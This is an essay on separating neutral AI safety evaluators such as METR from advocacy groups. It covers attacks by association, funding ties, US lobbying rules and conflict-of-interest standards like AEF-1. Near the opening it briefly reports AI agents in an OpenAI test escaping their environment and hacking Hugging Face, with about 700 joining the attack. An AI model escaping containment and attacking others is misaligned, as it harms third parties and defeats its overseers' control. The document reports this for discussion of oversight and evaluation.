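# Keeping neutral AI safety expertise visibly separate from advocacy

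## What expert bodies and advocacy groups do, and how attacks exploit the link between them

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some AI safety organisations test AI systems and report what they find, and others campaign for laws. Many of these organisations share donors, and their staff often know one another. Opponents of a finding can therefore point to the campaigners connected with it instead of disputing it.

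In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, investigated with Redwood Research, another non-profit. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Less than three weeks after their report came out, Bass (2026), a commentator on X, wrote that nobody could trust METR for independent assessments of AI because, he said, its funders also fund groups that "promote AI Doom". He named the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. He disputed none of METR's numbers but dismissed its work as a whole. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, as Curi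 reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

METR presents itself as a neutral expert body, an organisation that reports evidence and how uncertain it is without campaigning for particular policies. It is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. An advocacy group, by contrast, openly campaigns for particular policies. "Neutral" describes what a body does in public, and its staff may well hold strong private opinions about AI.

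Bass targeted METR's attack surface. An organisation's attack surface is all the facts about it, such as its funders, staff ties and past statements, that an opponent could use to discredit its findings. A bad-faith attack is criticism meant to discredit a speaker regardless of the merits of what they said. Because the definition depends on the critic's purpose, such an attack can consist entirely of true facts.

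### Four kinds of policy work

Dividing organisations into experts and advocates is a little coarse. Anton Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, a blog post from early 2025, distinguished four ways of working on policy:

- Communicating neutral expert opinion. This means stating what leading scientists agree on, plus the few suggestions that follow almost automatically. Leicht's comparison is the IPCC, the UN panel that summarises climate science. METR's measurements belong here, and so does Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation.
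- Policy research, which works out what governments could do and what would probably follow. GovAI, a British research institute, does this, as does the much older RAND Corporation in the United States. Researchers of this kind want both parties to take their results seriously, so they too gain from a reputation for neutrality.
- Outreach to policymakers: persuading legislators and officials to back a specific measure. Encode AI co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of large AI models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.
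- Public campaigning, which tries to make voters care. PauseAI, for example, stages protests for a halt to the training of more powerful models. Leicht thinks campaigners should be free to "make outrageous claims", a freedom that would ruin a testing laboratory.

Many organisations do more than one of these. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical research and in 2023 gathered scientists' signatures for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its lobbying affiliate was another co-sponsor of SB 1047. Policy research can also end in a call for action. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) covers a report that describes how a slower path to superintelligence might work and recommends a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

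Guidelight AI Standards is harder to place. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses it among the organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve that promotes independent testing. Guidelight also helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reported that Encode AI was the other non-profit behind the letter. Guidelight has broken no rule by appearing both among evaluators and behind a campaign, but an outsider who sees its name in both places will reasonably wonder which job it is doing.

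Even a body that only tests models sometimes makes policy recommendations. The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. These are third-party evaluators with ongoing, nearly employee-level access inside an AI company. In the letter, the forum asks AI companies, among other things, to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". This is a narrow policy recommendation, and the forum's members could get work from it. Most people would probably accept testers' advice on how to test. Advice on whether AI development should slow down is different, because the answer depends on values and politics as well as test results.

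### Where the shared ties come from

The ties between expert bodies and advocacy groups date from a time when few people took AI safety seriously. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism was founded in 2012 and became the parent organisation of Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history. The movement's best-known cause was at first global poverty, but some members came to believe that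 AI could threaten human survival and began to fund research on that risk and steer graduates towards working on it.

Until quite recently most academics wrote off AI safety as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Federal agencies also had little interest in funding it, so researchers turned to donors who already shared their worry. Leicht names Open Philanthropy as the most important of these donors, joined for a time by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect the growing number of donors it works with, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It directed more than $1 billion that year across all its causes. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counted more than $205 million from it since January 2024 for work on what the funder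 calls "navigating transformative AI".

A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of the training. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and ARENA, another training programme, both depend on their money. Graduates then take jobs in a few cities, mainly Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and sometimes in the same building. METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, according to METR's own disclosure, cited in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded.

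A field with one large donor and a few hundred specialists could hardly have avoided overlap, even without a conspiracy. Leicht calls the early years "an astoundingly successful first chapter", but the overlap lets anyone who looks connect almost any safety organisation with almost any other in a few steps.

### How an attack by association works

The attack begins with a tie, and public records contain many. Wang, writing in a student newspaper at Stanford, linked Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley, to effective altruism through a forum account opened in 2015, a conference talk in 2016 and a directorship at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Wang added that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Each item may well be accurate, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year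 before Hedley joined Longview, so Longview received the money before he arrived. A reader who sees the two facts side by side will probably not work that out.

Next the attacker picks the most contentious view anywhere in the network and attributes it to the expert. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) introduces METR as an evaluator whose chief executive has advocated "fringe ideological positions like open borders". Her views on immigration have no bearing on how many agents attacked Hugging Face, but mentioning them can lead a conservative reader to place METR on the opposing side. The attack need not involve ideology. In an example Leicht gives, Senator Ted Cruz portrayed GovAI as a foreign agent. Once a label is notorious, the attacker can apply it without finding a particular opinion to attribute to the expert. Forlini describes Donald Trump and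 other opponents of regulation using attacks on effective altruism to discredit the much wider public worry about AI.

Once readers believe a group holds a certain view, they treat its finding as a product of that view. Bass wrote that METR and the journalists are "selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem", all with the same money. Crozier (2026) cast doubt on the groups' independence just by putting quotation marks around a word in the headline, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Readers then treat an estimate of 700 agents as something such people would say, rather than as a number that could be right or wrong.

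The attacker doesn't reply to the evidence, even when it has clear weaknesses, as it did in the Hugging Face case. The investigators used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence, and some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data, as MINT Research notes. A critic who doubted the figure of 700 could have started with these problems, but that would have been slow and would have damaged one finding at most. An attacker can find an organisation's tie to advocacy in an afternoon and use it equally well against everything the organisation publishes.

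Leicht described this pattern more than a year before the September 2026 campaign against METR. He warned that opponents attribute advocates' contentious ideas to scientists close to those advocates, and that an unclear boundary between the two groups encourages this.

### Telling a bad-faith attack from fair scrutiny

Many of the claims in these attacks are true, and METR's staff have published some of them. Patel (2026) tells listeners at the start of *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Hugging Face investigation with two others, earlier led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving. A 2024 copy of *Holden Karnofsky*, a page on METR's site, disclosed that an unpaid adviser was married to the president of Anthropic. METR's head, Barnes, has written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting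 incentives", giving the example that it will consider donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. It gives readers grounds to discount claims they must take on the evaluator's word. This matters a good deal when an AI company holds the raw material and few people can look at it. It matters less when others can check the evidence, and a conflict of interest never shows that a finding is false. The attack moves from "these people might be biased" to "this is wrong" and relies on nobody noticing that the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

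Bass's version is also flawed because no report METR could write would count against it. He claims that METR needs Anthropic to prosper, because its funders' wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, and that METR also profits from public fear of AI. A reassuring report on Anthropic would then be evidence that METR was protecting the company, and an alarming one would be evidence that it was profiting from fear.

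To tell such an attack from fair scrutiny, it helps to ask whether the critic engages with the finding, holds both sides to the same standard, and says what would resolve the objection.

Gyges does well on them despite being a harsh critic. He flatly rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies accept embedded evaluators such as METR. He argued that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR's ties to Anthropic were directly relevant, because the question was whether METR is fit for that role. Gyges praised METR's candour and named his standard, the independence that the law requires of an accountant doing an audit, which would generally rule out someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR could try to meet that standard or argue that it is the wrong one.

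Readers can learn very little about a criticism from its tone. Bak-Coleman calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank", but he judges the evaluators by their own demand for meaningful independence and acknowledges that a few members of the forum are outside the network he describes.

The same standard applies to the safety side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the "follow the money" attacks for their own motives. He grants that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. Without that concession and some answer to the critics' claims, he would be using the same kind of attack against them.

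These questions are an imperfect test of bad faith, because they cover a critic's conduct and bad faith depends on motive. Someone who sincerely believes that money explains everything will fail them, while a shrewd opponent can appear to pass by demanding more independence than any organisation could achieve. A critic who fails them may still raise facts that matter. Bass offered data for his claim that the foundation behind most of this funding holds more than half its portfolio in Anthropic stock. If he is right, METR has a conflict of interest to deal with, whatever his motive for pointing it out.

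## The case for separate organisations

When one organisation both tests AI systems and campaigns for laws, readers can reasonably ask whether the campaign influenced the test results. The most direct remedy is to put the two jobs in different organisations. Leicht has made a detailed case for doing this in AI safety. He criticises what he calls the "full-stack" organisation, which does some research, publicises it and then takes it to legislators. He thinks each of these jobs gets harder when the same organisation also does the others.

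### What each job loses by sharing

Leicht's first argument concerns scientific consensus. Campaigners like to put distinguished scientists at the front of a movement, hoping that the public will think it speaks for the experts, but this can also make the scientists look like campaigners. If an organisation collects scientists' signatures for a modest statement about risk and then lobbies for a contested bill, the bill's opponents can describe the signatories as lobbyists. Leicht accepts that opponents will attack in any case, but argues that organisations have some influence over how well the attacks work.

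Combining the two roles also makes campaigners less free to be blunt. Leicht imagines an official who has just scraped orange paint off a fur coat and won't be inviting Stop Fur Coats Now to join an advisory group. Throwing paint may still help the cause by getting people talking, but the group that throws it can't also advise. An organisation that wants to do both will usually choose caution and campaign timidly. In early 2025 Leicht saw most of the money and skilled staff in AI safety going to cautious full-stack organisations, which left public campaigning to small groups at the fringe. Money for open campaigning has since become much easier to find. Public First Action, a campaign group that backs AI regulation, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

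Third, policy research has to be usable by more than one party. The leaders of research organisations often have most influence when a government appoints them to a technical post, and whoever appoints them will worry about a backlash if they have a partisan record. Advocates, by contrast, can gain a lot by taking sides, because a politician who acts on their advice then has allies who will defend the decision. Leicht thinks combining research and advocacy in one organisation hurts both, because the advocates hold back for the researchers' sake and the researchers lose credibility anyway.

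He also argues that outsiders see AI safety organisations as one block, so a failure by any of them damages all of them. His example is SB 1047, which a few organisations did all they could to pass. When the bill failed, most of the others "got caught in the blast". If outsiders could tell the organisations apart, one group could take a large political risk without risking the others' reputations.

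Leicht supports these arguments with reasoning and examples but doesn't measure how much credibility anyone lost. Bass's attack on METR best fits the first argument.

### When one organisation can do both

Plenty of think tanks combine research with advocacy and do well. Leicht names three situations in which the combination works:

- Nobody has politicised the subject yet, and someone needs to draw attention to it. He thinks this explains much of the early success of AI safety organisations.
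- The parties already agree on the goal and lack only the technical means. RAND had this advantage in its best years, when both American parties wanted military and technological supremacy.
- A party or movement needs ideas and arguments for its own use. The Cato Institute does this for the American right and the Fabian Society for the British left, and neither has to look neutral to its own side.

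In 2025 Leicht judged that the first two no longer described AI. Campaign groups are now raising tens of millions of dollars for elections, so his judgement looks even more likely to be right. The third could apply, but only to an organisation that a party regards as its own, and he found very few such organisations in AI safety.

Public First Action has since tried something close to this. According to Axios, it is tied to one political action committee that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats. Each can make its case in terms familiar to its party, but anyone can see that the same group is behind both.

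Leicht would probably call that a partial separation. He warns against treating his advice as a matter of "Machiavellian cleverness and pretense", because organisations that only pretend to be separate rarely convince anyone. He wants the organisations to hold different views and to disagree in public, even about bills that other safety groups support. Outsiders might believe such disagreement because the organisations give something up by voicing it.

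Hidden ties do far more damage when discovered than ties an organisation has admitted. A reader replied under Leicht's post that pretence is easier than he thinks, because a small organisation could present itself as firmly conservative while its staff quietly kept their friends on the other side. That might work for a while, but Wang found a forum account from 2015 when writing about Guidelight's chief executive.

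### Evaluators and the lobby for evaluations

Evaluators have a special problem because some of the laws that safety groups want would create demand for evaluators' work. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for evaluations. In effect, he writes, those groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' future income. He sees good historical reasons for the shared funding. Companies would pay for narrow checks on their products, but few customers wanted tests for dangers that might arrive years later, so safety donors paid for those. He still expected opponents to link the evaluators to the lobbyists, which they did in 2026.

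His example of the danger is Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and helped to draft SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models to hire outside auditors. On 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded, launched publicly with tools for testing and securing AI models. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, reported that he might have a significant conflict of interest.

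Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which check whether a company did what it said it had done, and that Gray Swan had no plan to sell them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would need data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. Both points are reasonable. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor, and that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to him, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

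Hendrycks removed the conflict of interest within ten days of the launch, at great personal sacrifice, but people still associated the story with the bill. Leicht thinks this "arguably cost a lot of intermediary political support". Nothing shows that it decided the outcome. The bill passed both houses, and critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li had attacked it mainly as a threat to innovation (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

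Leicht proposes separating "doing good evals" from "obligating others to order evals". Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with less attachment to the cause, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Who hires and directs the evaluators matters more than whether they are businesses. Gray Swan was already a business, and that made the accusation plausible. A commercial evaluator whose customers are AI companies also has a reason to please them, so the plan depends on governments or other outsiders paying for the work.

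### What a neutral body can say

Separating organisations raises the question of what the neutral one may talk about. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, offered an answer in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which distinguishes four roles for scientists:

- A pure scientist publishes research and stays out of policy.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers without saying what they should do. One such question is whether a model can help a novice break into a company's network.
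- An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action, and so tries to narrow the choice.
- An honest broker sets out the range of options and their likely consequences, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker's own values. Pielke, in *Pielke on the Fringe*, compares this to a travel website that lists every flight with its price and stops.

Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate. He objects to stealth advocacy, which means promoting a policy while claiming only to report the science. He warns in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that people who call themselves "science communicators" without deciding which role they are in easily slip into stealth advocacy. He also thinks a single person can hardly be an arbiter or a broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows all the relevant facts. Groups do it better, which supports giving the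 job to an institution whose members disagree with one another.

Neutrality is harder when the facts are uncertain and people disagree about values. In Pielke's account, scientists can then act only as advocates or honest brokers, as 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* explains. An evaluator can act as an arbiter on how many AI agents joined an attack, but not on whether to slow AI development. To stay neutral on the second question, a body has to describe several options fairly, including ones its staff dislike.

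The same article criticises the idea that science settles the facts and policy simply follows. If people believe that, the way to defeat a policy is to discredit the scientists, and politics becomes an endless dispute about credentials. This is a further reason for separation, because an expert body that never claims its findings require a particular law gives that law's opponents less reason to attack the findings.

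The best-known institution built on this principle is the IPCC, whose reports are meant to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. In practice, it makes conditional statements, such as that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. It does not say that governments ought to choose that limit, or that a carbon tax is the right way to meet it. The IPCC has still been attacked, and Pielke himself has accused it of stealth advocacy.

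The *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar rule. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what the risks are and how well methods for managing them work, but makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. The report left governments to decide which mistake was worse. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, argues for particular policies, but in his own name. One important difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the contents later, whereas the AI report's writers had the final say over their text.

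Leicht describes well what goes wrong when evaluators don't recommend what to do. They publish alarming results, companies release the models anyway, and everyone gets used to ignoring the results. He would like each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to unrestricted release. He acknowledges that this would strain an evaluator's mandate, and suggests that a separate body could combine the results and make the recommendation.

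METR's stated aim is close to the arbiter's role. In an online discussion of Anthropic's safety policy, a commenter described METR's strategy as being "boring and neutral and straightforward" and aiming to "explain not persuade". The commenter was probably Barnes, since they described how they had framed METR's purpose over the years, and another participant addressed METR's representative as Beth.

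METR has not kept to that role entirely. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Barnes said that METR also did policy work, recommending measures along the lines of responsible scaling policies. In these policies, an AI company commits not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it has certain safeguards. Recommending them to companies is very different from lobbying for a law, but it is advocacy in Pielke's sense, since METR was promoting one option over others.

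Neutrality can also make experts too quiet. Barnes has listed the wish to be "neutral experts rather than an advocacy group" among the main reasons researchers hold back criticism of AI companies, along with confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over people who work with them. A neutral body therefore needs to make clear that reporting unwelcome facts about companies is part of its job.

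### How far apart is far enough

Organisations can separate research from advocacy to different degrees. The weakest arrangement is separate teams within one organisation. This helps because it can stop policy staff from editing test results, but the teams still share a name, chief executive, board and bank account. A critic can use the shared name alone to tie the research to the campaign.

In the United States, the next step is usually to pair a charity with an affiliated lobbying organisation. The charity, a 501(c)(3) in the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction but may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. The affiliate, a 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction.

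How much may the charity lobby? By default the law uses a vague test of whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of its work. Under section 501(h) most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. The rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* give this result for a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable purposes:

| Part of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
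| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

The charity could spend its whole $400,000 limit on direct lobbying, which means approaching legislators itself. It could spend up to a quarter of the limit, or $100,000, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a bill, according to the Code of Federal Regulations and Political Law Briefing (2026). If it spent $500,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $100,000 excess, or $25,000, and if it overspent heavily over four years, it could lose its tax exemption. The limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity.

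Under these rules, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. A charity can therefore call for a worldwide pause in AI development, or press a regulator to tighten its rules, without using any of its lobbying allowance. It can also publish a study that favours a particular bill, provided the study sets out the facts fully and fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators. The rules were not designed to keep experts neutral, and an outsider who takes charitable status as a sign of neutrality is mistaken.

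The Center for AI Safety, a charity, has a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which calls itself a nonpartisan advocacy organisation. The charity also does advocacy, which its *About us* lists as one of its three main activities, alongside research and field-building. Nathan Calvin, the Fund's senior policy counsel, has said that its founders created it partly because legislators kept asking for help and they wanted a vehicle for "more direct policy work", which he said charities can't do. That overstates the law a little, because charities can do some lobbying. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts the charity's 2024 budget at $7.2 million, so under the numerical test it could have spent roughly $510,000 on lobbying that year. The Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in the same year, according to its tax return on Siviq. If the charity had paid for that work and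 for the lobbying by the Fund's own staff, it would probably have exceeded its limit, so the Fund had a practical purpose.

The arrangement is much weaker as a signal to outsiders. Hendrycks runs the charity and is also the Fund's unpaid president, for about five hours a week. The Fund's return gives the charity's web address as its own, and the two share a suite in San Francisco. Even friendly writers confuse the two. Astral Codex Ten named the charity as a co-sponsor of SB 1047, although the co-sponsor was the Fund. The Fund also said on its return that it was not related to any other organisation. That may be correct, because the form defines "related" by legal control, but few outsiders would describe the two as unrelated.

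Separate boards and staff would deal with most of this. The two organisations would have no directors, executives or offices in common, and neither could instruct the other. The Fund already has its own executive director, Varun Krovi, but only two voting directors, one of whom counts as independent. A full split would require Hendrycks to choose between the charity and the Fund. Even then, critics could point to where people used to work, whom they know and who pays them. Bass attacked METR by pointing to its funders, although METR has its own management and does not belong to any campaign group.

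Having separate funders is the strongest form of separation and the hardest to arrange. Leicht admits that many safety organisations must take money from the same few donors or go without. He hopes specialisation will help, since a group known for its work on national security or labour can approach donors who would never fund "AI safety". But new donors bring their own ties. Anthropic gave $20 million of the money that Public First Action raised, so an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models would gain little by replacing its present donors with Anthropic. Even with separate funders, ties from past jobs and friendships would remain.

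Outsiders also need to check that the funders are different, but American law doesn't guarantee that they can. A 501(c)(4) can keep its donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees. An evaluator could publish every donation it received and still couldn't show that none of its donors also paid for an anonymously funded campaign.

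## The case for disclosing ties and managing conflicts of interest

Even separate organisations draw on the same few donors and specialists, and many of those specialists have worked for AI companies. One response is to accept that ties will exist for now, publish them, and limit what they can influence. Medical journals do roughly this when they ask authors to list payments from drug companies, because turning away everyone who has been paid would exclude many of the specialists who know the drugs best.

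Evaluators have a practical reason to disclose ties and manage conflicts of interest instead of requiring strict separation from AI companies. METR needs people who understand how these companies train and test their models, so it competes for staff with the companies themselves, where pay is rising fast. If it refused anyone who had worked at an AI company, or who might want to later, it would have fewer researchers and would probably do worse evaluations. Disclosure also lets an evaluator explain a tie before a critic brings it up.

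### The tools

The simplest tool is to publish who pays. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, has an *Independence and Transparency Policy* under which it publishes each year the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, employees of two companies whose models Transluce might test supplied 38% of its revenue, with 6% coming from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were all donations without conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing.

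For that figure, Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding would not count, and neither would an independent foundation with most of its money in Anthropic stock. So the share of revenue from donors who gain when AI companies do well is at least 38%.

The reason for attaching a disclosure to each report is that few readers of a test result will look up the tester's annual figures. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must state whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. It must also disclose any free computing it used in the research. If a developer paid for an evaluation, both Transluce and the developer must say so. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

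Recusal goes further, because it keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of the work. Transluce recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Small teams find this difficult. METR's team at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so losing one would have seriously weakened the team.

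An outright ban on equity is stricter still. Transluce as an organisation holds no shares in AI developers and no other asset tied directly to their value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists holding no equity in the company under evaluation as a condition of independence. Extending a ban to individual staff is hard on the people an evaluator most wants to hire, since former employees of AI developers may own shares in a private company that are difficult to sell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) instead supports recusal for anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does.

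A cooling-off period is a fixed wait before someone can move between a company and the body that checks it. Under American law, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such periods restrict evaluators' careers and could make recruitment harder, and concludes that disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their seriousness is likely to matter more. This is a fair point about a young field, but it also means that evaluators give up one of the stronger protections because it would be inconvenient.

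Finally, evaluators can refuse to let funders control what they publish. Transluce takes no money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for full editorial control and rules out any payment that depends on the findings.

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, generally asks companies to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. METR has so far charged nothing.

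| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies for evaluations | None so far | Allowed with disclosure; none so far | Generally expected, at market rate |
| Other support | Employee donations below half of funding, none from senior decision-makers; free model access | Employee donations, with the share published yearly; free computing, disclosed in research | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
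| Staff with a conflict | "Reasonable person" test | Recusal for significant financial interests | Recusal for financial interests |

A fee makes an evaluator depend on its customer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. But outsiders can at least see a fee and know what it paid for, while a donation from a company's employee may be larger and attract less notice.

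### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. It covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the text, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR, Transluce and SecureBio, another evaluator, were early adopters.

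Its main requirements on ties are these:

- Control. Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Conflict policy. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations. Transluce wrote its own policy to be consistent with this.
- Disclosure. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This includes a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator. The evaluator must also answer whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously employed by the company or a direct competitor.

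An evaluator is therefore ruled out if the tested company controls it, while a competitor's shareholding only has to be disclosed. The forum's later open letter is stricter about ownership, saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, which would include competitors.

Evaluators helped write the standard they now have to meet. Professions often begin this way because practitioners know where the problems are. But practitioners also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

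### Disclosure in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 made these practices somewhat harder to maintain. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, but did not pay it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

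One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report and answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, but the question didn't cover an obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers any tie that a reasonable person would think could bias the work. Talks about a job clearly meet that test. The test can catch ties that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it relies on the organisation to judge itself, and people who like and trust a colleague may not see what an outsider would. A stricter rule would take evaluators off a project as soon as job talks began.

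The conflict matters more because readers could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

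These terms were new. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they adjusted some wording after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Readers who know that Anthropic had a veto can treat the review with suitable caution.

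METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This partial disagreement with its host is some evidence of METR's independence. It can't show whether the evaluator's job prospects softened the review, since a critical assessment can still be milder than it would otherwise have been.

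### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's first post criticised the funders and staff that evaluators share. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compared the standard unfavourably with conflict policies in medicine and science. He complained that it runs to about 19 pages, against about one for the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is longer partly because it also covers other subjects, but his specific criticisms are more serious.

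The easiest criticism to accept is that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for an AI company during the evaluation, so someone who left the week before can truthfully answer "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then received credit on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent employment. Similarly, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

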